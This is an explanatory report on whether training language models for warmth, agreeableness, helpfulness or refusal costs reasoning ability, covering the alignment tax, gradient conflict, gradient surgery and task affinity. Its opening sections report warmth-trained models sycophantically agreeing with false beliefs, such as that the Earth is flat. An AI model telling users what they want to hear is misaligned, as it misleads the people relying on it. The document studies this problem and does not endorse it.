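# Does Training Social Dispositions Help or Harm Reasoning in Language Models? The Evidence from Gradient Conflict and Task Affinity

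## What is a social disposition, and what might training one cost?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before releasing a model as an assistant, a company usually trains it further to be friendly, agreeable, eager to help and unwilling to assist with harm. The same model must also solve equations, write code and recall facts. Since at least 2021, researchers have asked whether training a model in these social behaviors damages those abilities, and they disagree.

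*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) illustrates this effect with a message from a user who has been feeling down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model replies that there might be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The model trained for warmth offers sympathy and then says, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

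That wrong answer could mean that the model has lost the fact, in which case it will also fail when someone asks the question neutrally. Or the model may still have the fact but yield to the user, in which case it will answer the neutral question correctly. The same distinction applies to mathematics, where a model that has lost ability fails a problem even when nobody has offered an opinion, while one that yields drops a correct solution once the user proposes a different number. Social training could also improve the model's ability, so that it solves more problems than before.

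Ibrahim and colleagues found that scores on grade-school mathematics held roughly steady after warmth training while errors on factual and medical questions rose, which suggests that the models were yielding to users more than losing ability. Yielding explains some errors less clearly than it explains the flat Earth example. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary gives the example of a user asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes bring relief. The user has stated no belief, so there is no obvious view for the model to yield to.

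### Disposition, skill and tone

A social disposition is a standing tendency in how a model treats people, such as warmth, agreeableness or readiness to refuse. A social skill is an ability to understand or influence others, such as working out that a character in a story holds a false belief or getting a good price in a negotiation. A person can have the skill without the disposition, as a swindler who reads others well but has no warmth does, and the same can be true of a model. The two also need different training data, since many tests of social skill have right answers and a friendly manner does not. If practice at negotiation improved a model's reasoning, that would not be evidence about the effect of training warmth.

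Tone is narrower than disposition, since it covers only how a reply is worded. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave the small open model Llama 3.1 8B a series of personas and asked each version where to buy steroids. The original model declined in one line, the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger. All of them refused, so the tone changed but the disposition to refuse did not.

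One way to tell a real disposition from an act is to test whether it survives prompts designed to break superficial role-play. Maiya and colleagues found that trained personas held up better under such prompts than personas that came only from a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They also let each model choose which of two traits to express and had another model judge which one it had picked. The trait rankings of three different models correlated at 0.44 on average before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the same persona training had moved quite different models toward the same preferences.

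Training a model's tone can also change its disposition. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer friendliness and good intent. To train it, they instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. Models trained on the rewrites nevertheless agreed with more falsehoods. The researchers compared only a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals, so some of the others may have softened the content, though probably not enough to explain the whole effect.

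### Four behaviours that need separate evidence

The social dispositions in this report are warmth, agreeableness, general conversational helpfulness and refusal. Agreeableness is a readiness to go along with others, and it becomes sycophancy when the model agrees with a user's false belief. General helpfulness covers following instructions and giving replies that people prefer. Refusal means declining requests when complying would help cause harm.

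Results for one of these dispositions may not hold for another, even if both count as "alignment". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which of two replies people would prefer, some on judgments of helpfulness and others on judgments of harmlessness. A model trained on only one of these did much worse than chance on the other. It would have scored near chance if the two qualities were unrelated, so the much lower score means that they often conflict. Training on both kinds of judgment largely fixed the problem, and larger models handled the mixture better.

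Warmth and refusal are also separate dispositions. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models became less factually accurate but refused harmful requests about as often as before. We therefore need a further argument before applying measurements made after refusal training to warmth training.

### How training changes a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine what it computes. The smallest model in the warmth experiments has eight billion. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and training lowers the loss through many small changes to the parameters. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the examples are ordinary text and the loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token.

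Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues in the same way on example replies that the model learns to imitate. For $N$ prompts $x_i$ with example replies $y_i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the example reply. Nothing in this formula marks which part of a reply matters. The sympathetic opening, the sentence length and the medical fact all enter the sum on the same terms.

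Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on replies that it writes itself. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out a procedure that much later work followed. About 40 contractors first wrote good replies for an SFT stage. They then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. If people preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the reward model's loss on that pair is

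$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is its score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply gets the clearly higher score. Finally the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever the raters happened to like ends up in the reward, including being agreed with if they liked that.

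Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a programmed check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) defines such a reward as coming from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models". The function might test whether the final number is right or whether a program runs correctly. Developers rely on RLVR to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When the function checks only the final number, kindness in the response does not affect the reward.

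Any of these methods can train all the parameters or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a parameter matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has almost 17 million. Ibrahim and colleagues used rank 8 for four of their five models. LoRA restricts the form of the change, but the correction still affects every input that passes through the matrix, including algebra problems.

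Training a standard language model to be kind can affect its arithmetic because the model uses the same weight matrices for both. An update that makes sympathetic phrases more likely also changes, if only slightly, how the model computes a sum. Researchers call the effect interference when training on one task lowers performance on another, and positive transfer when it raises performance.

How much the computation changes depends partly on the training text. Distribution shift is a difference between the fine-tuning data and the data on which the model was trained or is later tested. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example to show how fine-tuning on such data differs from prompting with it. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will confidently predict 64. A model fine-tuned on that list instead will not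 predict 64 straight away, because fine-tuning changes its general estimate of what text looks like. A prompt affects only one reply, while fine-tuning on unusual text makes such text more likely in every reply.

### The early history of the alignment tax

The alignment tax is capability that a model loses through training for desired behaviour. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic discussed the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Their own test did not use RLHF. They gave models of between 13 million and 52 billion parameters a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models noticeably worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, they found a small tax that did not depend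 strongly on model size, both with the prompt and after context distillation, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to behave as though the prompt were present. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the tax did.

The small models programmed worse when given the prompt. A prompt changes no parameters, so training on a competing goal cannot have caused the drop. Askell and colleagues suppose that the prompt confused the models.

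In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the tax after actual RLHF, on versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. The disposition was general helpfulness in following instructions. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, and on translation from French to English. The researchers tried two remedies, both visible in the quantity that their training maximised:

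$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before RLHF. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the model more for drifting from the replies it gave before RLHF, and a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to continued training on pretraining text. Training on pretraining text worked fairly well. It reduced the drops in performance on all the affected tests and raised the HellaSwag score above the original GPT-3's, though reading comprehension and translation still lagged. The drift penalty did not work. In the smallest model, even a $\beta$ one hundred times the default failed to restore the reading scores, and it lowered the reward considerably. A plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to replies to customer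 prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts seldom require.

The same training also had benefits. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that elicit common misconceptions, the new models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A single training run can evidently produce both interference and positive transfer.

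Bai and colleagues, also in 2022, reported the most optimistic result of the period. They used RLHF to train models for helpfulness and harmlessness together, then averaged accuracy over seven tests of language and knowledge. Small models became less accurate, a loss they call a severe "tax". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same as before when it did. RLHF also made models that had already specialised in code better at programming. Bai and colleagues warn that extrapolating from alignment research on small models alone could be misleading.

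However, size cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the scores of Ouyang and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model also fell. The choice of tests explains part of it, since the seven that Bai and colleagues averaged do not include translation, SQuAD or DROP. The HellaSwag results are harder to explain, because both groups used that test and got opposite results.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how these losses build up as OpenLLaMA-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, was trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote several replies to a prompt and was trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward climbed, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense question answering first improved and then declined, so whether a researcher reported a gain or a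 loss would have depended on when training stopped. Early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changing the model all reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF, a surprisingly crude method, gave the best compromise.

All four studies are dated. Their models did not write out long reasoning before answering, and the tests mostly covered reading, translation, common sense and short programs. The studies offer little direct guidance on multi-step mathematics in a current model, but they produced the main explanations that later experiments have had to distinguish between.

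### Rival explanations

These explanations do not exclude one another, and the right one for warmth may be the wrong one for refusal.

Competition for parameters is the most direct explanation. On this view, kindness and algebra require different values of the same parameters, so training that improves one must worsen the other. Performance should then fall even on plain mathematics problems that include no user opinion, and it should fall further in small models, which have fewer parameters to spare. The severe losses that Bai and colleagues found in small models fit this explanation, as does the finding from the warmth experiments that only the smallest model scored worse on a broad knowledge test.

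Others blame a mismatch in the training data. Example replies often come from contractors or a different model, in a style the model being trained would never produce, and SFT teaches that style along with the disposition. If that is the cause, training the same disposition should reduce accuracy less when the examples are in the model's own words. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that a reasoning model trained on refusal kept far more of its accuracy when it had first reworded the training replies itself.

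Alternatively, the model may lose no ability and only change how it trades pleasing a user against correcting one. Mathematics scores would then hold steady, and errors would be concentrated where the right answer means contradicting the user. Ibrahim and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They suggest that a model could have learned the habit from human conversations in which warmth and honesty conflict, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. They also found that merely instructing a model to be warm lowered its accuracy, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than those from training. At least part of the effect therefore requires no change to the parameters.

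The remaining possibility is mutual support, where social training improves reasoning because both draw on something in common. Lin and colleagues found weak evidence of this when they averaged only the lowest layers of their model, the ones nearest the input. Both the reward and the task scores went up, which they attribute to basic features, such as better representations of words, that serve both goals. The programming gains reported by Bai and colleagues also suggest mutual support but are harder to interpret. They attribute the gains to better instruction following, and a model that has learned to do what the prompt asks will score higher on a programming test even if it reasons no better.

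## How can one training goal undo another?

If kindness and algebra compete for a model's parameters, a single small training step that improves its kind replies should make its algebra slightly worse. Researchers can calculate the size of this effect from two vectors, both of which they can estimate during training.

### A step on the social goal alone

Suppose a developer trains a model with two losses. The reasoning loss $L_r$ measures how badly the model predicts worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the social loss $L_s$ measures how badly it predicts warm or tactful replies. Each loss has a gradient, the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. A loss rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, so training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If $g_r$ and $g_s$ are the two gradients, a step of size $\eta$ on the social data alone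 moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_s$.

Over a short distance, a loss changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with the displacement. For the reasoning loss this gives

$$L_r(\theta - \eta g_s) - L_r(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(g_r \cdot g_s).$$

The inner product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. If it is positive, the social step also lowers the reasoning loss, which is called positive transfer, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss, which is called gradient conflict.

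The inner product mixes two quantities that are worth keeping apart:

$$g_r \cdot g_s = |g_r|\,|g_s|\cos\varphi.$$

The norm $|g|$ is the length of a gradient. The cosine similarity $\cos\varphi$ of two gradients depends only on their directions and runs from $-1$ (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). Papers on gradient conflict often report only the cosine.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with reasoning gradient $g_r = (3, 1)$, social gradient $g_s = (-1, 2)$ and learning rate $\eta = 0.01$. Lowering the first parameter helps reasoning and hurts the social goal, while lowering the second helps both. The inner product of the gradients is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = -1$. Their norms are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the cosine is about $-0.14$ and the angle between them is slightly more than 90 degrees. One social step lowers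 the social loss by about 0.05 and raises the reasoning loss by about 0.01.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth using only a loss on rewritten chat replies. Training of this kind does not correct the parameters if reasoning gets worse.

### A step on both goals together

Developers can also train on both kinds of data at once, much as Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into RLHF. The step then follows the sum of the two gradients, and the reasoning loss changes by

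$$-\eta\, g_r \cdot (g_r + g_s) = -\eta\left(|g_r|^2 + g_r \cdot g_s\right).$$

In the example this is $-0.01 \times (10 - 1) = -0.09$, compared with $-0.10$ without any social data. The conflict slows the model's progress in reasoning by a tenth, but the model still improves.

If the social gradient is twelve times longer but points in the same direction, it becomes $(-12, 24)$. The cosine is still $-0.14$, but the inner product is $-12$ and the reasoning loss changes by $-0.01 \times (10 - 12) = +0.02$. The model gets worse at reasoning even though every step includes reasoning data.

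Conflict is therefore not yet harm. In joint training the reasoning loss rises only if $|g_r|^2 + g_r \cdot g_s$ is negative. Writing the inner product in terms of the cosine and dividing by $|g_r|$ turns this into

$$|g_s|\,|\cos\varphi| > |g_r| \quad \text{with } \cos\varphi < 0.$$

In the example, the social gradient has to grow more than tenfold before this condition holds. Readers therefore can't tell from a cosine whether joint training does damage unless the norms are also reported. Two gradients of equal length can never do this kind of harm to each other, though they cancel if they point in exactly opposite directions. Giving the social data a larger weight in the sum has the same effect on the condition as lengthening $g_s$.

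### Curvature and longer distances

All of this assumes that the gradient stays the same over the step. It does not, and curvature measures how fast it changes along a given direction. Including it adds a second-order term. For a displacement $\delta$,

$$L_r(\theta + \delta) - L_r(\theta) \approx g_r \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reasoning loss. Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, a displacement of length $d$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa d^2$.

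This matters most for a model that is already good at reasoning. At an optimum of the reasoning loss, $g_r$ is zero, so the first-order term is zero for any social gradient and the cosine is undefined. Yet moving the parameters by 0.1 along a direction of curvature 40 raises the reasoning loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 40 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. In the example, one social step covers a distance of about 0.022, which raises the loss by only about 0.01 along such a direction. Between four and five steps in the same direction cover 0.1 and raise the loss by twenty times as much.

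A near-zero gradient is thus poor evidence that social training is safe. The two goals may have little to do with each other, or the model may be at the bottom of a steep valley in the reasoning loss, which the next few hundred steps will carry it out of. Where the reasoning loss is flat in the direction that training moves the parameters, moving them the same distance barely raises the loss. Early stopping and penalties on changing the parameters both shorten that distance, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that both reduced forgetting.

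### Gradient surgery and related methods

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers proposed several methods for keeping training goals from interfering with each other. These methods are now mostly of historical interest, because researchers tested them on image recognition, simulated robots and translation models far smaller than today's assistants. But later work on language models uses their vocabulary and often their formulas.

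The best known is PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced. At each step the algorithm computes a separate gradient for every task and checks the cosine between each pair. If it is zero or positive, nothing changes. If it is negative, the algorithm removes from one gradient the part that opposes the other:

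$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{|g_r|^2}\, g_r.$$

It then does the same to $g_r$, using the original $g_s$. With more than two tasks, it adjusts each task's gradient against the others in random order. Finally, it adds the altered gradients and passes the sum to the usual optimiser.

In the example, the projected social gradient is $(-1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{10}(3, 1) = (-0.7, 2.1)$. Its inner product with $g_r$ is $-2.1 + 2.1 = 0$, so a small step along it does not change the reasoning loss to first order. Projection reduces progress on the social loss by a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$, which is only 2% here but would be about half if the cosine were $-0.7$.

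Projecting the reasoning gradient gives $(2.8, 1.4)$, and the full PCGrad step follows $(2.1, 3.5)$. The reasoning loss then falls by 0.098, compared with 0.09 without PCGrad. When the social gradient is twelve times longer, the reasoning loss rises by 0.02 without PCGrad but still falls by 0.098 with it, and PCGrad slows progress on the social goal by less than 1%.

Yu and colleagues write that "conflicting gradients are not detrimental on their own", since the average gradient still points downhill for the combined loss. They blame three conditions together, which they call the tragic triad: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the curvature is high. The longer gradient then sets the direction of the step. Because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and hurts the other task more than expected from their gradients. In a two-parameter example,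 the optimiser reaches the floor of a steep valley and stalls there.

They also prove a theorem about a single step on two tasks. It gives conditions under which PCGrad ends at a combined loss no higher than an ordinary step would reach. One condition compares the cosine with the similarity of the two norms,

$$\cos\varphi \le -\frac{2|g_r||g_s|}{|g_r|^2 + |g_s|^2}.$$

The fraction equals 1 when the gradients are equally long and shrinks towards 0 as they become unequal. In the example it is 0.94, far above the 0.14 needed. Making the social gradient twelve times its original length would only lower the fraction to 0.23, and reaching 0.14 would take about twenty times. The theorem also requires high curvature and a large step, at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a lower bound on the curvature along the combined gradient. An ordinary step of that size overshoots so far that it does not lower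 the combined loss at all, so the guarantee covers only training that is already going badly. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad can also help when they are not met.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, a single network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller collection and about 70% of the fifty in the larger. Without PCGrad, the same network learned fewer than half the tasks in either collection. Yu and colleagues also checked directly for the triad on two of the tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. Conflict between gradients of unequal norm was common until the network began to solve the second task, and then became rarer.

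Three related methods differ from PCGrad in what they change. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017), which predates PCGrad, adjusts the length of each gradient but not its direction. It continually reweights the losses to keep the gradient norms on a common scale, and gives a longer gradient to any task that is learning slowly. In its strictest setting, the norms become equal, which is enough to rule out first-order harm between two goals by the condition above.

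Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, objected that PCGrad treats a cosine of zero as good enough for every pair of tasks. They were training one model to translate between English and 25 other languages, and found that related languages had similar gradients, so even a positive cosine could be unusually low for French and Spanish. Their method uses a running average of each pair's cosine as a target and alters the gradients whenever the current value falls below it. PCGrad is the special case in which the target is always zero.

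Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), introduced by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, starts from the average gradient. It uses the first-order estimate given above to predict how much each task would gain from a candidate step. Among the steps within a fixed distance of the average gradient, it chooses the one that most helps the task that gains least. Liu and colleagues object that PCGrad can stop at any point where no task can improve without another getting worse, even if that point strongly favors some tasks over others. CAGrad provably converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero.

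### Unequal gradients in reinforcement learning

Whether joint training does damage depends heavily on how unequal the tasks' gradient norms are. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) measured these norms directly during RLVR on three open language models: Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. None of the tasks was social. One set consisted of competition programming, the number puzzle Countdown, mathematics problems and questions about financial tables. The other consisted of three mathematics datasets, ranging from basic arithmetic to hard problems. Every task was equally likely to supply each training prompt, so differences in dataset size could not produce an imbalance.

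A gradient computed from a batch of examples is the true gradient plus noise. Across billions of parameters, the squared noise adds up to a large number, which makes the gradient's norm hard to measure. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients, in which independent noise cancels on average. To save computation, they did this only for the model's last attention block, as a stand-in for the whole model.

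With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In the all-mathematics set, the squared norm for arithmetic reached 33 times that of the others. The norms themselves differed by factors of about 3.9 and 5.7. By the condition for joint training, the larger gradient would make the other task worse only if the cosine were below roughly $-0.26$ in the first case or $-0.17$ in the second. Wu and colleagues do not report cosines, but a strongly negative one seems unlikely between three kinds of mathematics, so the imbalance there probably slowed progress on the harder problems more than it reduced ability.

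Large gradients did not mark the tasks with the most left to learn, which would have justified their size. Wu and colleagues defined learning gain as the rise in average reward around a given step. Programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved quickly at first and then hardly at all, but it kept producing the largest gradients in its set.

They also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, which should have helped if larger gradients meant the model had more to gain from training on those tasks. Average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons and rose by less than a percentage point in the other. The largest drop was from 69.7% to 66.0%, for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mathematics tasks.

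Differences in curvature could explain why one task has a larger gradient than another with just as much left to learn. Take a loss of the form $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa x^2$, whose lowest value is zero. Its squared gradient is $\kappa^2 x^2$, which is $2\kappa$ times the remaining loss. Since $\kappa$ is fixed within a task, the gradient shrinks as the remaining loss falls. But $\kappa$ differs between tasks, so if two tasks have the same remaining loss and curvatures of 40 and 1, the first has a squared gradient forty times as large. Wu and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They also looked for simpler causes, such as prompt length or average reward, and found none that held across tasks.

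Part of the imbalance may come from the algorithm. Wu and colleagues used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they score the same and the prompt contributes no gradient. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that, for this reason, tasks with more prompts that do produce a gradient dominate the update, even when the developer has given weaker tasks more weight. If a model solves every arithmetic problem in a batch on every attempt, there is also no arithmetic gradient for the social gradient to conflict with, although social training can still damage the model's arithmetic.

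For social dispositions, it matters in practice which goal has the larger gradient, but we cannot tell from Wu and colleagues' results. The gradients from a learned reward for pleasant conversation and a programmed check on a final answer could differ in size by more or less than those of the tasks in that study.

### The case for plain weighted sums

In 2022 two groups argued that the special optimisers were unnecessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of them, including PCGrad, with simply adding up the losses. They trained the plain sum with standard single-task techniques against overfitting, and no special method consistently beat it. On the Meta-World tasks, where PCGrad had looked strong, the gap disappeared once they stabilised the baseline, partly by changing how rewards were scaled.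 PCGrad also took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on a set of 40 face-recognition tasks.

They also proved that PCGrad is a way of reweighting the losses. In the running example, the PCGrad step $(2.1, 3.5)$ equals $1.1\,g_r + 1.2\,g_s$. An ordinary joint step has weights of 1 and 1, so PCGrad raises both weights and shifts the balance slightly toward the social goal. Most of its apparent advantage comes from the longer step, since an ordinary step 13% longer lowers the combined loss by the same amount. In the one-sided version, the projected social gradient $(-0.7, 2.1)$ equals $g_s + 0.1\,g_r$, which is the social gradient plus a tenth of the reasoning gradient. With two goals, gradient surgery amounts to adding some reasoning data and adjusting the amount at every step.

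If the method only chooses weights, a developer could choose them directly. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this on models that translate from English into both French and Chinese, a pair chosen because they expected strong interference. They trained a series of models with different fixed proportions of the two languages and plotted the losses, which formed a curve of possible trade-offs. PCGrad and the other special methods matched the trade-offs on that curve but never improved on them, and in most runs the weights they implied barely changed during training.

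Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier papers tuned their baselines too little. When they changed which three learning rates they tried, the best result varied six to seven times as much as when they changed the random seed. A new method can therefore seem better only because its competitor had a poor learning rate. They also found that a deeper network was a better use of computation than calculating separate gradients, which slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. A network four times as deep ran at about that slower speed and did better on both languages, whatever the balance between them.

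Neither group disproved interference. The curve that Xin and colleagues traced is evidence of it, since past a certain point better French meant worse Chinese. Their result concerns how to remedy interference. It also favours the idea that goals compete for capacity, because adding depth to the model moved the whole curve.

One of the two main replies, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), proved that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs in linear networks whose tasks share a hidden layer. If that layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the possible results can form several surfaces, and the balanced compromise where they meet may be out of reach for every choice of task weights. If the layer has at least as many units as tasks, all the tasks can reach their best possible loss at the same time, and any task weights will do. A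 language model with billions of parameters resembles the second case when it learns a few thousand friendly replies, but it is harder to say whether it still does when it must also preserve everything from pretraining.

The other reply, *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025), used experiments to argue that the critics had tested on problems that were too easy. On the task of predicting eleven properties of small molecules, equal weights left the shared network 136% worse on average than separate networks, while the best special method left it only 54% worse. Taking the weights this method had settled on and holding them fixed from the start also gave 54%. This supports both sides, since fixed weights were enough but the special method had found them. The fixed weights were also less reliable, and with one learning rate the results ranged from about 50% to 95%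 worse. PCGrad itself barely improved on equal weights in the screening test. The study did not include language tasks or reinforcement learning.

Their measurements do support using the cosine as a diagnostic. Weighting the tasks equally worked as well as the special methods where each task's gradient had a cosine of about 0.7 with the average gradient, and fell furthest behind them where the cosine was about 0.3.

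### Later tests on language models

Compute and memory are less of an obstacle for one disposition and one reasoning goal than the older results suggest. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates that using PCGrad on 136 tasks with a three-billion-parameter model would require 9,180 projections per step and 816 gigabytes to store the gradients alone. With only two goals, the gradients for the same model would take up about 12 gigabytes at the same precision.

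Projection does nothing when gradients don't conflict. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) examines preference training for models that both interpret and produce images, where the gradients for the two abilities were nearly perpendicular. PCGrad then reduces to ordinary averaging and leaves any difference in norms unchanged. We would expect nearly perpendicular gradients from unrelated goals in a model with billions of parameters, because two random directions in so many dimensions have a cosine very close to zero. The likelier problem is then a difference in norms, which can be addressed by a method that balances them or by a different weighting.

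Some developers also care about one goal more than the other. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) presents a method for making a model forget certain material while keeping its other abilities. The method projects only the forgetting gradient and leaves the gradient that preserves those abilities unchanged. Safety researchers have similarly used projection to protect reasoning during refusal training.

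*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the weighted-sum argument. The researchers trained models of seven and eight billion parameters on both mathematics and general chat. The social disposition here is conversational helpfulness, as scored by a reward model. Even with nine mathematics prompts for every chat prompt, the mixed model did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. Applying gradient surgery separately within each module of the network beat plain mixing by an average of 4.3 points for the Llama model and 4.5 for the Qwen model.

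This need not contradict Kurin's and Xin's results. Surgery on the whole gradient is equivalent to weighting the two goals with one pair of weights at each step, whereas surgery by module gives each module its own pair, which no single mixing ratio can reproduce. However, Cai and colleagues took many of their training settings from earlier work, and Xin and colleagues had shown how much a badly chosen learning rate can distort such a comparison. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for the plain mixture and try more finely spaced proportions.

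## Can task affinity predict which goals help each other?

Cai and colleagues had to train a mixed model and compare it with one trained on mathematics alone to find out that chat training held back mathematics. Repeating this for every combination of goals soon takes too much compute, so researchers have looked for a measurement that predicts the result with less. Task affinity is a score for how much training on one task lowers or raises the loss on another. Most of the research on it concerns images, graphs or molecules, and the language-model studies mostly trained models on reasoning tasks, so it provides only indirect evidence about social dispositions.

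### One step and its effect

Task affinity measures how a training step on one task changes the loss on another. It therefore shows how much damage the step does, which gradient conflict alone does not.

The best-known version is Task Affinity Grouping (TAG), which Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*. It applies to a network in which all tasks share most of the parameters, $\theta_s$, and each task $j$ also has a few of its own, $\theta_j$. At training step $t$, the algorithm takes a trial gradient step on task $i$ alone, which moves the shared parameters to $\theta_{s|i}^{t+1}$. The affinity of task $i$ onto task $j$ is

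$$Z^t_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(X^t, \theta_{s|i}^{t+1}, \theta_j^t)}{L_j(X^t, \theta_s^t, \theta_j^t)},$$

where $X^t$ is the current batch of examples. If the step on task $i$ lowers task $j$'s loss from 0.80 to 0.76, the score is $1 - 0.76/0.80 = +0.05$. If the loss rises to 0.84 instead, the score is $-0.05$. Dividing by the earlier loss puts tasks with large and small losses on the same scale.

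That division is one reason the score need not be symmetric. For a small step, $Z_{i\to j} \approx \eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)/L_j$. The inner product is the same in both directions, but it is divided by the loss of whichever goal is being scored. The gradients in the earlier example were $g_r = (3, 1)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. If the learning rate is 0.01, the reasoning loss is 0.5 and the social loss is 2, a social step scores $-0.02$ on reasoning, while a reasoning step scores $-0.005$ on the social goal.

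The two scores can have opposite signs when curvature matters. Suppose the social gradient is $(1, -2)$, so the inner product is $+1$, and both losses have a curvature of 30 in every direction. The social step lowers the reasoning loss by 0.0025. The reasoning step is longer, so it overshoots and raises the social loss by 0.005. The cosine between the gradients can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

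### Which visual tasks to learn together

The question of which tasks help each other came from computer vision. *Taskonomy* (2018) measured transfer between 26 visual tasks, such as estimating depth or finding edges, by testing how well a network trained on one could be adapted to another. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as the first large-scale study of its kind.

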